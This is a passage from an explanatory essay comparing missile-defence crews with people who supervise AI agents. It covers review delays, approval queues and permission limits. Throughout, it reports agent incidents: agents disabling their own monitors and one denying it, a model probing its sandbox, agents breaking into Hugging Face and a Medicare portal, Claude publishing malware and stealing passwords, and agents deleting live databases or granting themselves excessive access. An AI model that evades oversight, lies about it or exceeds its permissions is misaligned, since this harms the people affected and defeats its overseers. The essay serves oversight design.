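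If the fighter account is right, the case shows little about supervising an automated weapon, because a pilot close enough to see the F-15Es would have chosen to fire at each one. It would instead show that direct human control does not prevent friendly fire. A later loss also suggests this. On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary finding blamed another U.S. aircraft, which people familiar with the incident believed was also an F-16. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the full investigation is still open, so this explanation could change too.

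### What the two jobs have in common

Like missile crews, people who supervise AI agents look for rare mistakes among many correct actions. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI checks its staff's coding agents with an AI model, which reviews tens of millions of interactions. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million actions, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, so a person reviewing them would have good reason to expect each new one to be false.

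Supervisors in both jobs also rely heavily on what the machine reports. A Patriot crew saw the computer's symbol for a missile, and an agent's supervisor often reads the agent's summary of its work. If the agent has misinterpreted the task, its summary will probably repeat the error. The supervisor needs a record that the agent did not write, such as a log of commands kept by a separate system.

People in both settings are under pressure not to interrupt the system. Patriot crews were trained to engage early because a missile might get through if they waited. A person who stops an agent delays a colleague's work immediately, often unnecessarily, and gets little credit for preventing harm that nobody sees. This pressure is milder than in combat, but it is constant and probably grows as the agent's record improves.

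### What makes agents easier to supervise

Most agent tasks can wait while engineers study a failure, but an army under missile attack cannot switch off its defences to do the same. IT Brief New Zealand reports that after a model misbehaved during a limited internal rollout, OpenAI halted access to it, studied the failures, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and redeployed the model on a restricted basis.

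Waiting for approval is therefore often cheap. Leaving aside harmless actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks, approval is worth it when:

chance the action is harmful × share of harmful actions caught × size of the harm > cost of the wait

Suppose each review costs $10 in delayed work, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions. Requiring approval is then worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than $12,500. On those numbers, a company should require approval before an agent deletes a customer database, but not before it rewords a draft.

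People can also undo many of an agent's actions, whereas a missile crew can at best destroy its own missile before it hits. The decision window can therefore stay open after an agent acts. If a company keeps every earlier version of a file for 30 days, a supervisor has that long to reverse a bad edit. A sent email, a payment or a published password may be impossible to undo after a few seconds. Even a reversible change can do lasting harm if someone relies on it before it is reversed, for example by shipping a product built from the altered file.

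Finally, managers can usually extend the deadlines for an AI agent's work, whereas an air defence crew cannot delay an incoming missile. There are exceptions, such as agents that control machinery. Stopping an agent at the wrong time can also cause damage. For example, an agent interrupted halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one.

### What makes agents harder to supervise

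A missile crew knows roughly what a mistake will look like because the weapon can do only a few things. An assessor could test Patriot's stop controls in all 40 combinations of state and action. An AI agent that chooses among 20 commands at each of 30 steps has about 10³⁹ possible sequences, even before counting what it can write inside each command. That is too many to test, and a supervisor may not recognise a harmful sequence they have never imagined.

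Agents may also respond to limits in unexpected ways. The model that OpenAI halted kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier systems had tended to stop. IT Brief New Zealand describes another case in which OpenAI told the model to report some results only in an internal chat, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions instead. A reviewer who knew the benchmark's rules but not OpenAI's instruction could have thought the model had acted correctly.

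One person may supervise many AI agents at once, whereas a Patriot battery has two people at consoles for one radar. If one person watches 20 agents that each act every 10 seconds, they have 120 actions a minute to check. Some mistakes may also be visible only when comparing what several agents did, such as when one agent deletes a file that another still needs.

Written explanations create a difficulty that radar symbols do not, because an agent can give a sensible reason for a wrong action as well as a right one. Suppose harmless actions come with a convincing explanation 95% of the time and harmful ones 90% of the time. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a convincing explanation lowers the chance that the action is harmful only to about 1 in 1,055. The explanation is useful mainly as a list of claims to check. For example, if an agent says "I deleted the folder because it was empty", a supervisor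 with access to a backup can check whether it was.

Unlike a Patriot battery, an AI agent may alter the monitoring meant to check it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported. One agent then denied this to the programmer it was working for, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not worked out whether its agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. In either case, the practical answer is to keep the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it.

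An agent's faulty code or leaked data may also go unnoticed for weeks, whereas people see within seconds that a missile has hit the wrong aircraft. Supervisors then learn slowly, because they rarely find out that something they approved was wrong. Even an early warning may not help. OpenAI missed several signs weeks before its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But it is hard to judge a missed alert fairly in hindsight without knowing how many similar alerts had proved harmless.

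### How much weight the comparison can bear

The best reason to apply the weapons evidence to AI agents is that much of it concerns human limitations. Experiments with drivers and air traffic displays also found slow understanding and fading attention. Weapons crews have advantages that many agent supervisors lack. Supervision is their main job during a watch, they drill for it, and their machine does one narrow task. If these crews miss the computer's mistakes, a programmer who approves an agent's commands between meetings may well do worse.

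In its account of one incident, OpenAI called for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which is the same answer navies reached with close-in guns.

But the comparison with better-trained crews is weak in one respect, because those crews failed in combat, with seconds or minutes to decide and their own lives apparently at risk. The crew that fired on the Tornado would probably have avoided the mistake by waiting, and an agent's supervisor can usually wait. Software teams can also easily record every action, replay a task hundreds of times and plant test errors. If a company has measured how many harmful actions its own reviewers catch, that figure is a better guide than anything it infers from a cruiser's crew in 1988.

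This objection is convincing about time, but much less so about information and attention. An extra hour won't help a reviewer who has only the agent's summary to read, or one who has approved the last 500 requests without finding a problem. The weapons cases are useful for identifying failures to test for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agent supervisors will fail.

| Finding from weapons and related research | Does it apply to agents? | What changes |
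|---|---|---|
| When mistakes are rare, most alarms may be false | Yes | The numbers of actions and alarms are larger |
| A second check helps only if it does not share the first one's errors | Yes | A monitor built on a similar AI model may share the agent's blind spots |
| A stop control can do something different in each mode | Yes | Testers also need to check programs the agent has started |
| A supervisor who approves everything adds no protection | Yes | Nothing important |
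| The decision window limits what a person can do | With changes | It ends when people can no longer undo the harm |
| Approval is safer when delay is cheap | With changes | Delay is usually cheap, but requests may be too numerous to read |
| Preset limits protect when people are too slow | With changes | Limits must cover many kinds of action, and the agent may look for ways around them |
| Drills with planted mistakes measure attention | With changes | They need more varied mistakes, including some with delayed effects |
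| Crews had about a minute, or a few seconds | No | Each agent action has its own window |
| Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft | No | Agents have different errors and different supervisors |
| Holding fire may let an attacker through | Mostly no | Usually nobody is attacking |

Destroying a Patriot missile in flight ends that attack, but stopping an AI agent may leave behind a program it has scheduled to run overnight, a second agent it has started or a password it has copied. Anyone testing the stop control should therefore stop the agent partway through a task, wait, and check whether anything it set in motion is still running.

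Research on vigilance also applies only partly to supervising AI agents. Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock continuously, whereas an agent's reviewer may read a queue of finished actions and can take a break without missing any. That should reduce the decline in attention over a long session, but people who almost never find a mistake still gradually stop expecting one.

The most dangerous habit to copy from missile crews is acting early when in doubt. They can justify it because an incoming missile may kill them if they wait. For most AI agents, pausing is the sensible response to doubt. The main exception is an agent defending a computer network during a live attack. Waiting may let the attacker in, so the agent's supervisor faces a choice much closer to a missile crew's.

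## Measuring whether people can review AI agents in time

Pausing a doubtful action helps only if someone sees it before the harm becomes permanent. A missile crew's time to decide depends on distances and speeds, while an agent supervisor's depends on how soon people look at what the agent did and how long they can still undo it. A company can measure the delay before review and the time available to undo an action from its ordinary records.

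### Comparing review delay with the time left to undo harm

Review delay is the time from an agent's action to a person's judgement of it. It includes the wait before anyone looks, which is often much longer than the reading. The comparison that matters is:

time to spare = time until the harm can't be undone − review delay − time to stop or reverse the action

If the answer is negative, the reviewer can only record the damage. These examples are invented:

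| Action | Time until harm is permanent | Review delay | Time to reverse it | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file that a backup keeps for 30 days | 30 days | 12 hours | 1 hour | About 29 days |
| Schedules a payment that the bank sends after 2 hours | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Sends an email that the mail program holds for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 5 seconds | None (almost 10 minutes late) |

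A review that takes 10 minutes can still stop the payment but is too late to stop the email, so a company can't set one review-time target for everything an agent does. In approval mode, a long review delay only slows the work. In veto mode, or when people read the records afterwards, it can make an override impossible.

The average review delay can make poor supervision look good if it leaves out actions nobody reviewed. If a supervisor reads 30% of an agent's actions within 20 seconds and never opens the rest, the average for the actions read is at most 20 seconds. A better measure is the share of consequential actions that a person judged while there was still time to intervene, counting every unread action as late. An action is consequential if it affects something outside the agent's own workspace or would be hard to undo.

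The time between checks also adds to the delay. If someone reads the agent's log once a day, an average of 12 hours passes before anyone sees an action, even if reading the entry takes a minute.

### How much one person can read

Suppose 20 agents each take 30 consequential actions an hour, 600 in total. A supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each action and never stops can read 180 an hour, or 30% of them. Reading everything would take at least four people. If a mistake shows up in only one action and a single supervisor picks actions at random, they have a 70% chance of never reading it.

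Most companies would therefore put a filter in front of the person, which passes on only the suspicious actions. A filter that passes 1% would send the reviewer 6 cases an hour. Each case now deserves a proper look, so allow 5 minutes on average, or 12 cases an hour. The simplest model of a single queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, gives the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision:

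average minutes to settle a case = 60 ÷ (cases the reviewer can settle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Share of actions the filter passes | Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to settle a case | Settled within 10 minutes | Settled within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 63% | 95% |
| 1.5% | 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 39% | 78% |
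| 1.9% | 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 12 | 100% | No limit | Falls towards 0% | Falls towards 0% |

At 2%, cases arrive exactly as fast as the reviewer can settle them. The queue still grows without limit, because the reviewer loses time whenever no case is waiting and can't recover it when several arrive together. The last two columns relate the queue to the decision window. If people can undo an action for only 10 minutes, a reviewer who is busy half the time still misses the deadline in more than a third of cases.

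The model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, that review times vary widely around 5 minutes, and that one reviewer takes the cases in order without a break. It also assumes that the agents carry on working while their cases wait. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

- If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the averages at 1% and 1.5% would fall to 7.5 and 12.5 minutes. The queue at 2% would still have no limit.
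- If the reviewer took 10 minutes off each hour, they could settle only 10 cases an hour. Treating that as slightly slower work, the average at 1% rises to 15 minutes and at 1.5% to an hour.
- If the agents ran all night and the reviewer worked 8 hours a day, even 1% would be too much, because 144 cases a day take 12 hours to review.
- If a second reviewer shared the queue, the average at 2% would be under 7 minutes.

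Cases also tend to arrive in bursts, because one misunderstood instruction can produce many suspicious actions. These bursts make the real delays longer than those in the table.

In approval mode the queue can't grow without limit, because each agent stops until someone has settled its case. With 20 agents and a filter that passes 2%, a case takes about 19 minutes and roughly three agents are idle at a time. A case can't cause harm while it waits for review, but the idle agents give the company a reason to want faster reviews, and reviewers can speed up most easily by reading less.

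With real filters, reducing the reviewer's workload means missing more dangerous actions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. Its "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with an AI model that filters the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the first flagged. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

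For the 600 actions, the first stage alone would produce 51 cases an hour and need at least five reviewers. Both stages together would produce about two and a half cases an hour, which one person could settle in an average of just over 6 minutes each, but they would miss more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real examples, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

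Anthropic's product also keeps many blocked actions out of the queue. When the filter blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer method by itself or asks the user directly for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the product goes back to manual approval.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Roboticists met this problem when one operator began to control several robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle:

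fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend with it before leaving it alone again. The 1 in the formula counts the robot the operator is currently dealing with. If an agent works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the formula gives 10/2 + 1, or six agents.

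Six is too many, because the formula assumes that no two agents need help at the same time. If they need help at random times, some will wait while the operator helps another. With the same averages, about four of the six would be working at any moment, whereas the formula implies five. People also need time to remember what each agent was doing, and may not notice straight away that an agent needs help.

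Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such waits to the calculation for drone operators in 2008. Their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The estimate fell by 36% even for a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. The same cuts would reduce the six agents to about four, or two in the worst case. These percentages suggest that the formula can overestimate how many agents one person can supervise, but they can't be used to correct its result because drones and office software differ.

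The formula also suits agents poorly because it was meant for robots whose performance declines visibly when nobody attends to them. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working quickly with no sign of trouble. A company should therefore measure neglect time up to the point where the agent could do permanent harm, even if it would stay productive for much longer.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

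The best usage data come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Users seem to move from approval mode to veto mode as they gain experience.

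That is a reasonable way to work if they are watching, but the interruption rate can't show whether they are. People who turn off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one, only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if they objected no more often. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People who use a tool 750 times probably differed from other users at the start.

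The time available varies widely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If reading the result takes 20 seconds, the fan-out formula gives about three agents per person, before allowing for waits. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes when they are using the agent to free themselves for other work.

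*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have needed less help, or people may have paid less attention. The study cautions that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the shift may just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves once they know the product.

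### What people approve

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article on auto mode had put the figure at 93%. Anthropic reads this high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without looking at them.

The rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting a task, so people evidently do read some of what an agent shows them. A plan comes up rarely and concerns what the person wants, whereas a permission request may be the fortieth that day and concern a command they half understand. People may often reject a plan as a matter of taste, though, so the 39% does not show that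 they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

Many users have also removed the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of those who used the text-based version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, for example by permitting any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anyone who assesses a system by its default settings would miss these changes.

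Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands, which an approval rate can't show. It used a research firm to hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

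The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like the decline Mackworth's volunteers showed, although people who reach 50 requests in one session may be the ones who click fastest. The automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The results also show how much a person would add to the filter:

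| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the filter allowed, or about 5%, and nearly 15% of those that it blocked. They tended to miss the same commands as the filter, so they were not a fully independent second check. Stopping a command if either the filter or the tester flagged it would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

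Letting the person overrule the filter would be far worse. If these testers had made the final decision on every command the filter blocked, and had behaved as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. People would probably look harder at a case that came with a warning. The queue calculation also allows them 5 minutes, while most clicks take seconds. But a company that lets reviewers make the final decision should test whether they use those 5 minutes.

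The study has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests they refused, so readers can't tell whether the testers recognised danger or were just willing to object. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the case for its own filter.

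In real use the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

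There is much less independent evidence on human reviewers. Outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic by attacking the filter, but they did not measure how well people review. Other organisations could come closest to checking Anthropic's figures by planting a few harmless fake dangers among the requests their own staff review. They would have plenty of opportunity, since Anthropic reports in its economic research that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

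Until then, the testers' results give a rough estimate of how well reading at random works. A supervisor who reads a random 30% of the actions and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones among them would stop about 4% of all dangerous actions. After 50 requests, when the catch rate is 5%, the supervisor would stop 1.5%.

### How long real incidents went unnoticed

Published incidents show how long review can be delayed when nobody is checking in time. Each involves at least two delays, which news reports often combine. Detection delay is the time until the agent's developer or operator discovers what it did. Disclosure delay is the further time until the people affected find out.

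| Incident in 2026 | How long the activity lasted | When the developer detected it | When those affected learned of it | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | About 3 days | 9 days after it began | Hugging Face announced a breach itself after 6 days | OpenAI began stopping the test runs after 9 days |
| OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare portal | About an hour | Within 54 days | The agency read OpenAI's email after 84 days | No known intervention |
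| Claude publishes a harmful software package | About an hour online | Less than four months later | Anthropic sent notices 3 days after detecting it | The software registry removed it automatically |
| Claude sends police a false tip | One web form | More than two months later | Anthropic told the police after 81 days | The website marked the tip as spam |

The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of messages in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reading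 one billion runs at 20 seconds each would take one person more than 600 years without sleep.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff found the message at 2:12 p.m. the next day. The agency checked that inbox daily, and a check every 24 hours should have found the email sooner, so even this short delay was longer than the procedure implied. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. (It counts 84 days from breach to email because it uses the American date, 18 June.)

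Detection therefore took up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, and disclosure took the rest. The delay in disclosure also weakened the defence, because from 12 August OpenAI knew that the portal had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on it, but the only people who could fix the flaw did not. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

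Missing the window for review does not always lead to serious harm. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both judgements are fair, because the effects were small but supervision was not the reason.

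Luck, or at least someone else's precaution, also limited the harm in Philadelphia. On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form, which the model filled in, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Most of the delay was therefore in detection, with disclosure taking less than three weeks.

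### When records exist but nobody reads them

The harmful software package shows how little time people can have to intervene. Claude Mythos 5 was taking a security test in which it had to break into a fictional company. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The registry's security system removed the program after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including one at a security company, whose passwords the agent took and used to get further in.

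To prevent all of this, a reviewer would have had to read the agent's log and act within minutes. Before the upload, the agent had tried several ways to get a phone number so that it could open an email account, which it needed to register. Anyone following the log live would have had plenty of warning, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

Nobody read those logs until OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The delay arose mainly because nobody had read the logs, rather than because the evidence was hard to recognise. The review covered 141,006 test runs, which would take one person about 98 working days at 20 seconds each, so software presumably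 did most of the sorting.

That first search also missed a case. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed this only in September. Anthropic states in its assessment of the four incidents that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. The records were complete and accurate, but the longest of them went unread for about six months.

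The Hugging Face case is a different kind of failure, because people at OpenAI saw the evidence early and reviewed it quickly, but wrongly let the agents continue. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a shared software store as a message board, and decided that the test could go on.

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) helps explain why. One team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know this and treated the problem as a fault in the software store. OpenAI had rebuilt the store by 8 July, and the agents got back onto the internet through it that day. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert.

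A company that recorded only how fast its staff responded would have scored well on 27 June. To be useful, the measure must also include the time until staff first judge the situation correctly and the time until the agent actually stops. The 8 July repair would not count as stopping the agent, because it held for less than a day.

### What the incident record leaves out

These cases can't be used to estimate a typical review delay, because three of the four were found through large searches of old records, which are bound to turn up things that went unnoticed for a long time. Actions blocked within seconds rarely become news. Anthropic mentions one such case, in which auto mode caught commands from Claude before they ran. The commands would have shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of work in progress.

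The three break-ins also happened in tests or internal work, with fewer safeguards than the public products have. Ordinary users experience smaller accidents that happen faster. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, spent $31.43 on groceries for a user who had only asked it to compare prices, according to the AI Incident Database. Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase. When an agent doesn't ask, approval mode becomes after-the-fact review without the user knowing, and the decision window is however long the shop allows for cancelling.

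Deletion can be even faster. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a report by the investor Matt Shumer that an OpenAI coding agent had erased most of the files in his home folder while tidying up. A second agent, started to review the work, had reportedly got the folder's location wrong and run a command that deletes everything it is given without asking for confirmation. Such a command runs in seconds or minutes, so a person could hardly have read it and intervened in time. Any chance of undoing the deletion afterwards depended on his backups.

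Public databases are a poor source of exact times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases are voluntary and don't systematically record what investigators need to identify causes. It gives the example of an agent's written reasoning, which developers usually keep private because it may be sensitive.

A company can fill that gap for its own agents by recording when an agent acted, when the harm became permanent, when a person first judged the action correctly, when the agent stopped, and when the people affected were told. For the Medicare breach, even the date the developer detected it is known only as "by 12 August".

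## Setting limits on agent actions that no one can review first

When an agent can finish an action before anyone reads about it, people have to do most of their supervising in advance. They can decide which actions need permission, which the software should delay, and which the agent should be unable to take.

In late April 2026, a coding agent working without such limits deleted a small software company's live database and its backups, which were on the same storage volume. The whole episode took nine seconds. Jer Crane, who was building the company, PocketOS, had given the agent a routine job in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes how the agent ran into a login problem and looked for a way round it. It found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to send the single command that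 deleted the data to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

Nobody could have reviewed that command in time. But well before that day, Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have made the deletion reversible.

### Sorting actions before the agent runs

The person setting the limits should start by listing what the agent's accounts and tokens allow it to do, which is usually more than its task requires. For each action, they then ask:

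1. Can someone undo it, and for how long? A backup counts only if somebody has actually restored data from it.
2. How far do the effects spread? They may stay in the agent's own workspace, reach the rest of the company, or reach outsiders.
3. How soon do the effects arrive? The comparison should be with a slow review, such as one over a weekend, and not with the average.

| What the answers show | Supervision | If nobody looks |
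|---|---|---|
| People can undo it, and the effects stay where the agent is allowed to work | Preset limits, with review afterwards | The action happens, within the limits |
| People can hold or undo it for longer than a slow review takes | A delay with a veto | The action becomes final when the delay ends |
| Nobody can undo it, but it is rare enough for someone to check properly | Prior approval | Nothing happens |
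| A mistake would be ruinous, or the approver couldn't recognise one | Prohibition | Nothing happens |

Prohibiting an action means giving the agent no account or token that could perform it. A person can still perform the action with a separate login. Instructing the agent not to do something is much weaker, because the agent may misread the instruction or not apply it to the case at hand.

Letting an action proceed after a delay unless someone vetoes it suits only actions whose consequences the company could bear, since they go ahead if nobody looks. Requiring approval is safer, unless people click through the requests, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Approval therefore works best when requests are rare enough to stand out.

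Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Reading a file is usually harmless, and so is using a valid token, but PocketOS lost its database when an agent did both. The list should therefore include each token, sorted by the most damaging action it permits. The same command may delete one old file or 10,000, so the number of files matters as well as the type of action. Anything missing from the list should need approval, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might try.

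### One agent in a company's cloud systems

Suppose a company uses one agent to manage its cloud systems, the computers and storage it rents from a provider.

| Action | Can people undo it? | How far it spreads | How soon | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Not if the agent passes on a secret | Usually nowhere | At once | Preset limits, later review |
| Editing a test copy | Yes, by rebuilding it | The test copy | Seconds | Preset limits, later review |
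| Emailing one customer | No | One person | Seconds | Delay with a veto |
| Emailing every customer | No | Thousands of people | Minutes | Prior approval |
| Deleting the live database | Only from a separate backup | Everyone who uses the product | Seconds | Prohibition |

Logs sometimes contain passwords, so software should remove the passwords before the agent reads the logs. The agent's account should also be unable to change or delete the logs, because reviewers will need them later.

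Editing the test copy is safe only if the agent can't reach the live system by mistake. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for the test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. The agent's login should work only on the test copy, so that an agent that confuses the two systems gets an error message instead of deleting data.

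The mail program could hold an email to one customer for an hour. An email to all 40,000 customers needs someone to approve the text and recipient list. The program could then send it to 50 people and wait two hours before sending the rest. If the approver missed a wrong price, one of the 50 might complain in time to stop the email from going to the other 39,950.

The agent should have no way to delete the live database. It can write a request, and an engineer can carry out the deletion after checking which database the request names. The engineer needs to check because agents sometimes guess what to delete. Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude tried to delete the job with the closest matching name.

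### How the limits work and how they fail

Narrow permissions limit the agent's account to what its task needs. The Tornado inquiry's call for tighter missile criteria supports this approach. Permissions fail when the agent can find a broader token, as at PocketOS, or can grant permissions itself. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the account, but an automatic check blocked it.

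Spending and rate limits cap the damage that can build up before anyone reacts:

greatest loss = loss per action × actions per minute × minutes until the agent stops

An agent that wrongly pays 100 refunds a minute, at $50 each, loses $150,000 in half an hour, but only $3,000 if it is limited to two refunds a minute. Limiting Patriot's hours in automatic mode limits the harm in the same way. A rate limit gives no protection when a single action does all the harm, as when PocketOS lost its database to one command. It can also fail if 20 agents each have their own limit but spend from the same account.

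With staged changes, the agent prepares a change and someone else applies it, so nothing happens by default, as in Patriot's approval mode. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway customer danniel-porto (2026) thought an agent had erased a database that had no backup. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. If the bot was right, staging had prevented the loss, but the customer hadn't understood that from the display. Staging also fails if the step that applies the change sounds like preparation, as the order to ready Patriot's launchers did.

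A backup protects against deletion only if the agent can't delete it too. It has to be independent, like a second source of information in air defence, and PocketOS's backup wasn't. A company should keep at least one copy under a separate account and practise restoring it, since a backup may be old or incomplete.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to recover a volume they deleted through its website, but a deletion sent by a program was immediate and permanent. An employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. As with Patriot's launcher controls, what looked like the same action had different effects depending on a detail that was easy to overlook.

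Railway restored PocketOS's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. After the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window would cover both routes. That is much better than no window, but a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday still becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

Automatic pauses stop an agent when something measurable goes wrong, such as a series of blocked commands. They don't depend on anyone speaking up, and in the Gettysburg shootdown nobody spoke up forcefully enough. But they need good data to trigger correctly. If Kevin Eyer is right, missing data kept the cruiser's own automatic block from working.

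A stop control should work even if the agent ignores it, so it belongs in a system the agent can't change. The software company MuleSoft sells one that sits in a gateway between agents and the services they use. An operator can block one request, one session, one agent or all of a customer's agents. The narrower options are useful because people hesitate to shut everything down when they aren't sure something is wrong. Patriot's "engage hold" button was similarly narrow. But a gateway can stop only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent with an access token for another route could keep acting.

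### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

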